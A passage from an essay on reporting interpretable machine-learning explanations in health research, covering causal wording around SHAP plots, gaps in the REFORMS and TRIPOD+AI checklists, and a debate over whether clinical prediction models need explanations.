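The interval of 3 to 9 applies to the learner, so researchers should not reuse it unchanged in the population wording. If they chose to compare five and seven hours after seeing a plot, they also need to test the population claim on new data. The causal wording would also be wrong if the model included a mediator, such as body weight.

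A single word can move a claim from one row to another. The attrition study calls its top features "drivers", which suggests causes, although its data are synthetic. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality does not mean that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. But it also suggests using SHAP explanations when counselling patients, who may well read them as causal.

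Recommendations deserve the same scrutiny as results. Researchers who report that short sleep is associated with high blood pressure make a causal claim if they add that adults should therefore sleep longer. *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, which covers 1,170 articles, rated both recommendations for action and the phrases that link exposures to outcomes.

### What existing guidelines ask for

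Kapoor and colleagues developed REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for science based on machine learning. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 main items for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Neither checklist has an item on SHAP, PD or ALE, and each covers only part of the protocol above.

| Protocol item | Kapoor and colleagues | Collins and colleagues |
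|---|---|---|
| Question and estimand | Population, but no estimand for an explanation | Population and outcome, but no estimand for an explanation |
| Tool, version and settings | Code and computing environment in general | Availability of the analysis code |
| Performance on new data | Yes, with uncertainty | Yes, with confidence intervals |
| Dependence and sparse regions | No | No |
| Data used for the explanation | Only data for training and evaluation | Only data for development and evaluation |
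| Refits and interval | Only uncertainty of performance | Only uncertainty of performance |
| Other accurate models | Descriptions of all models, but not their explanations | Comparisons of performance, but not of explanations |
| Features examined and correction | Justification of statistical tests | Choice of initial predictors, study protocol and registration |

The gap in REFORMS is partly due to its scope. It defines science based on machine learning as research that uses a model's performance as evidence, which doesn't fit a study whose evidence is a SHAP plot well. Researchers could still easily extend some of its guidance to explanations. REFORMS separates claims about patterns in the world, about a trained model and about a learning algorithm, and addresses how far each one generalises. It also notes that equally accurate models can differ in their predictions and other properties.

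A SHAP plot does not satisfy item 12e or item 14 of TRIPOD+AI. Item 12e requires researchers to report the measures and plots they used to evaluate the model's performance, and item 14 requires them to report any approaches they used to address fairness. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* overstates these requirements when it cites the two items as requiring transparent explanation and fairness evaluation, and then recommends SHAP.

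*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* fills some of the gaps by warning about correlated features, sparse data and causal interpretations, and by explaining in detail how to estimate prediction error by repeated resampling. However, it computes its PD and ALE curves from a single forest and does not recommend refitting the model or reporting intervals. An epidemiologist who followed the chapter would know the uncertainty in the model's accuracy but not in the age curve.

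### Should clinical models come with explanations at all?

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues that trust in a clinical prediction model should not depend on explanations. It is hard to avoid interpreting explanations causally, so doctors may trust a model because its explanation confirms their beliefs, or reject a useful one whose explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The paper proposes basing trust on rigorous validation of the predictions and on studies of how the model affects decisions that doctors and patients make together.

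This is convincing for a model used only for prediction. The simulated kidney-disease model of Carriero and colleagues had an implausible age pattern, but a doctor who rejected it for that reason would have lost a useful tool.

Explanations can still help find errors that routine validation misses. Kapoor and colleagues describe a sepsis model from the health-technology company Epic that used antibiotic prescriptions as a feature, although doctors typically prescribe them after diagnosing sepsis. Old records from another hospital could contain the same pattern, so the model would seem accurate there too. A high SHAP value for antibiotics might alert someone to the problem, but so would reading the list of features carefully. Testing the model prospectively, before doctors have made the diagnosis, would show how much of its accuracy remains.
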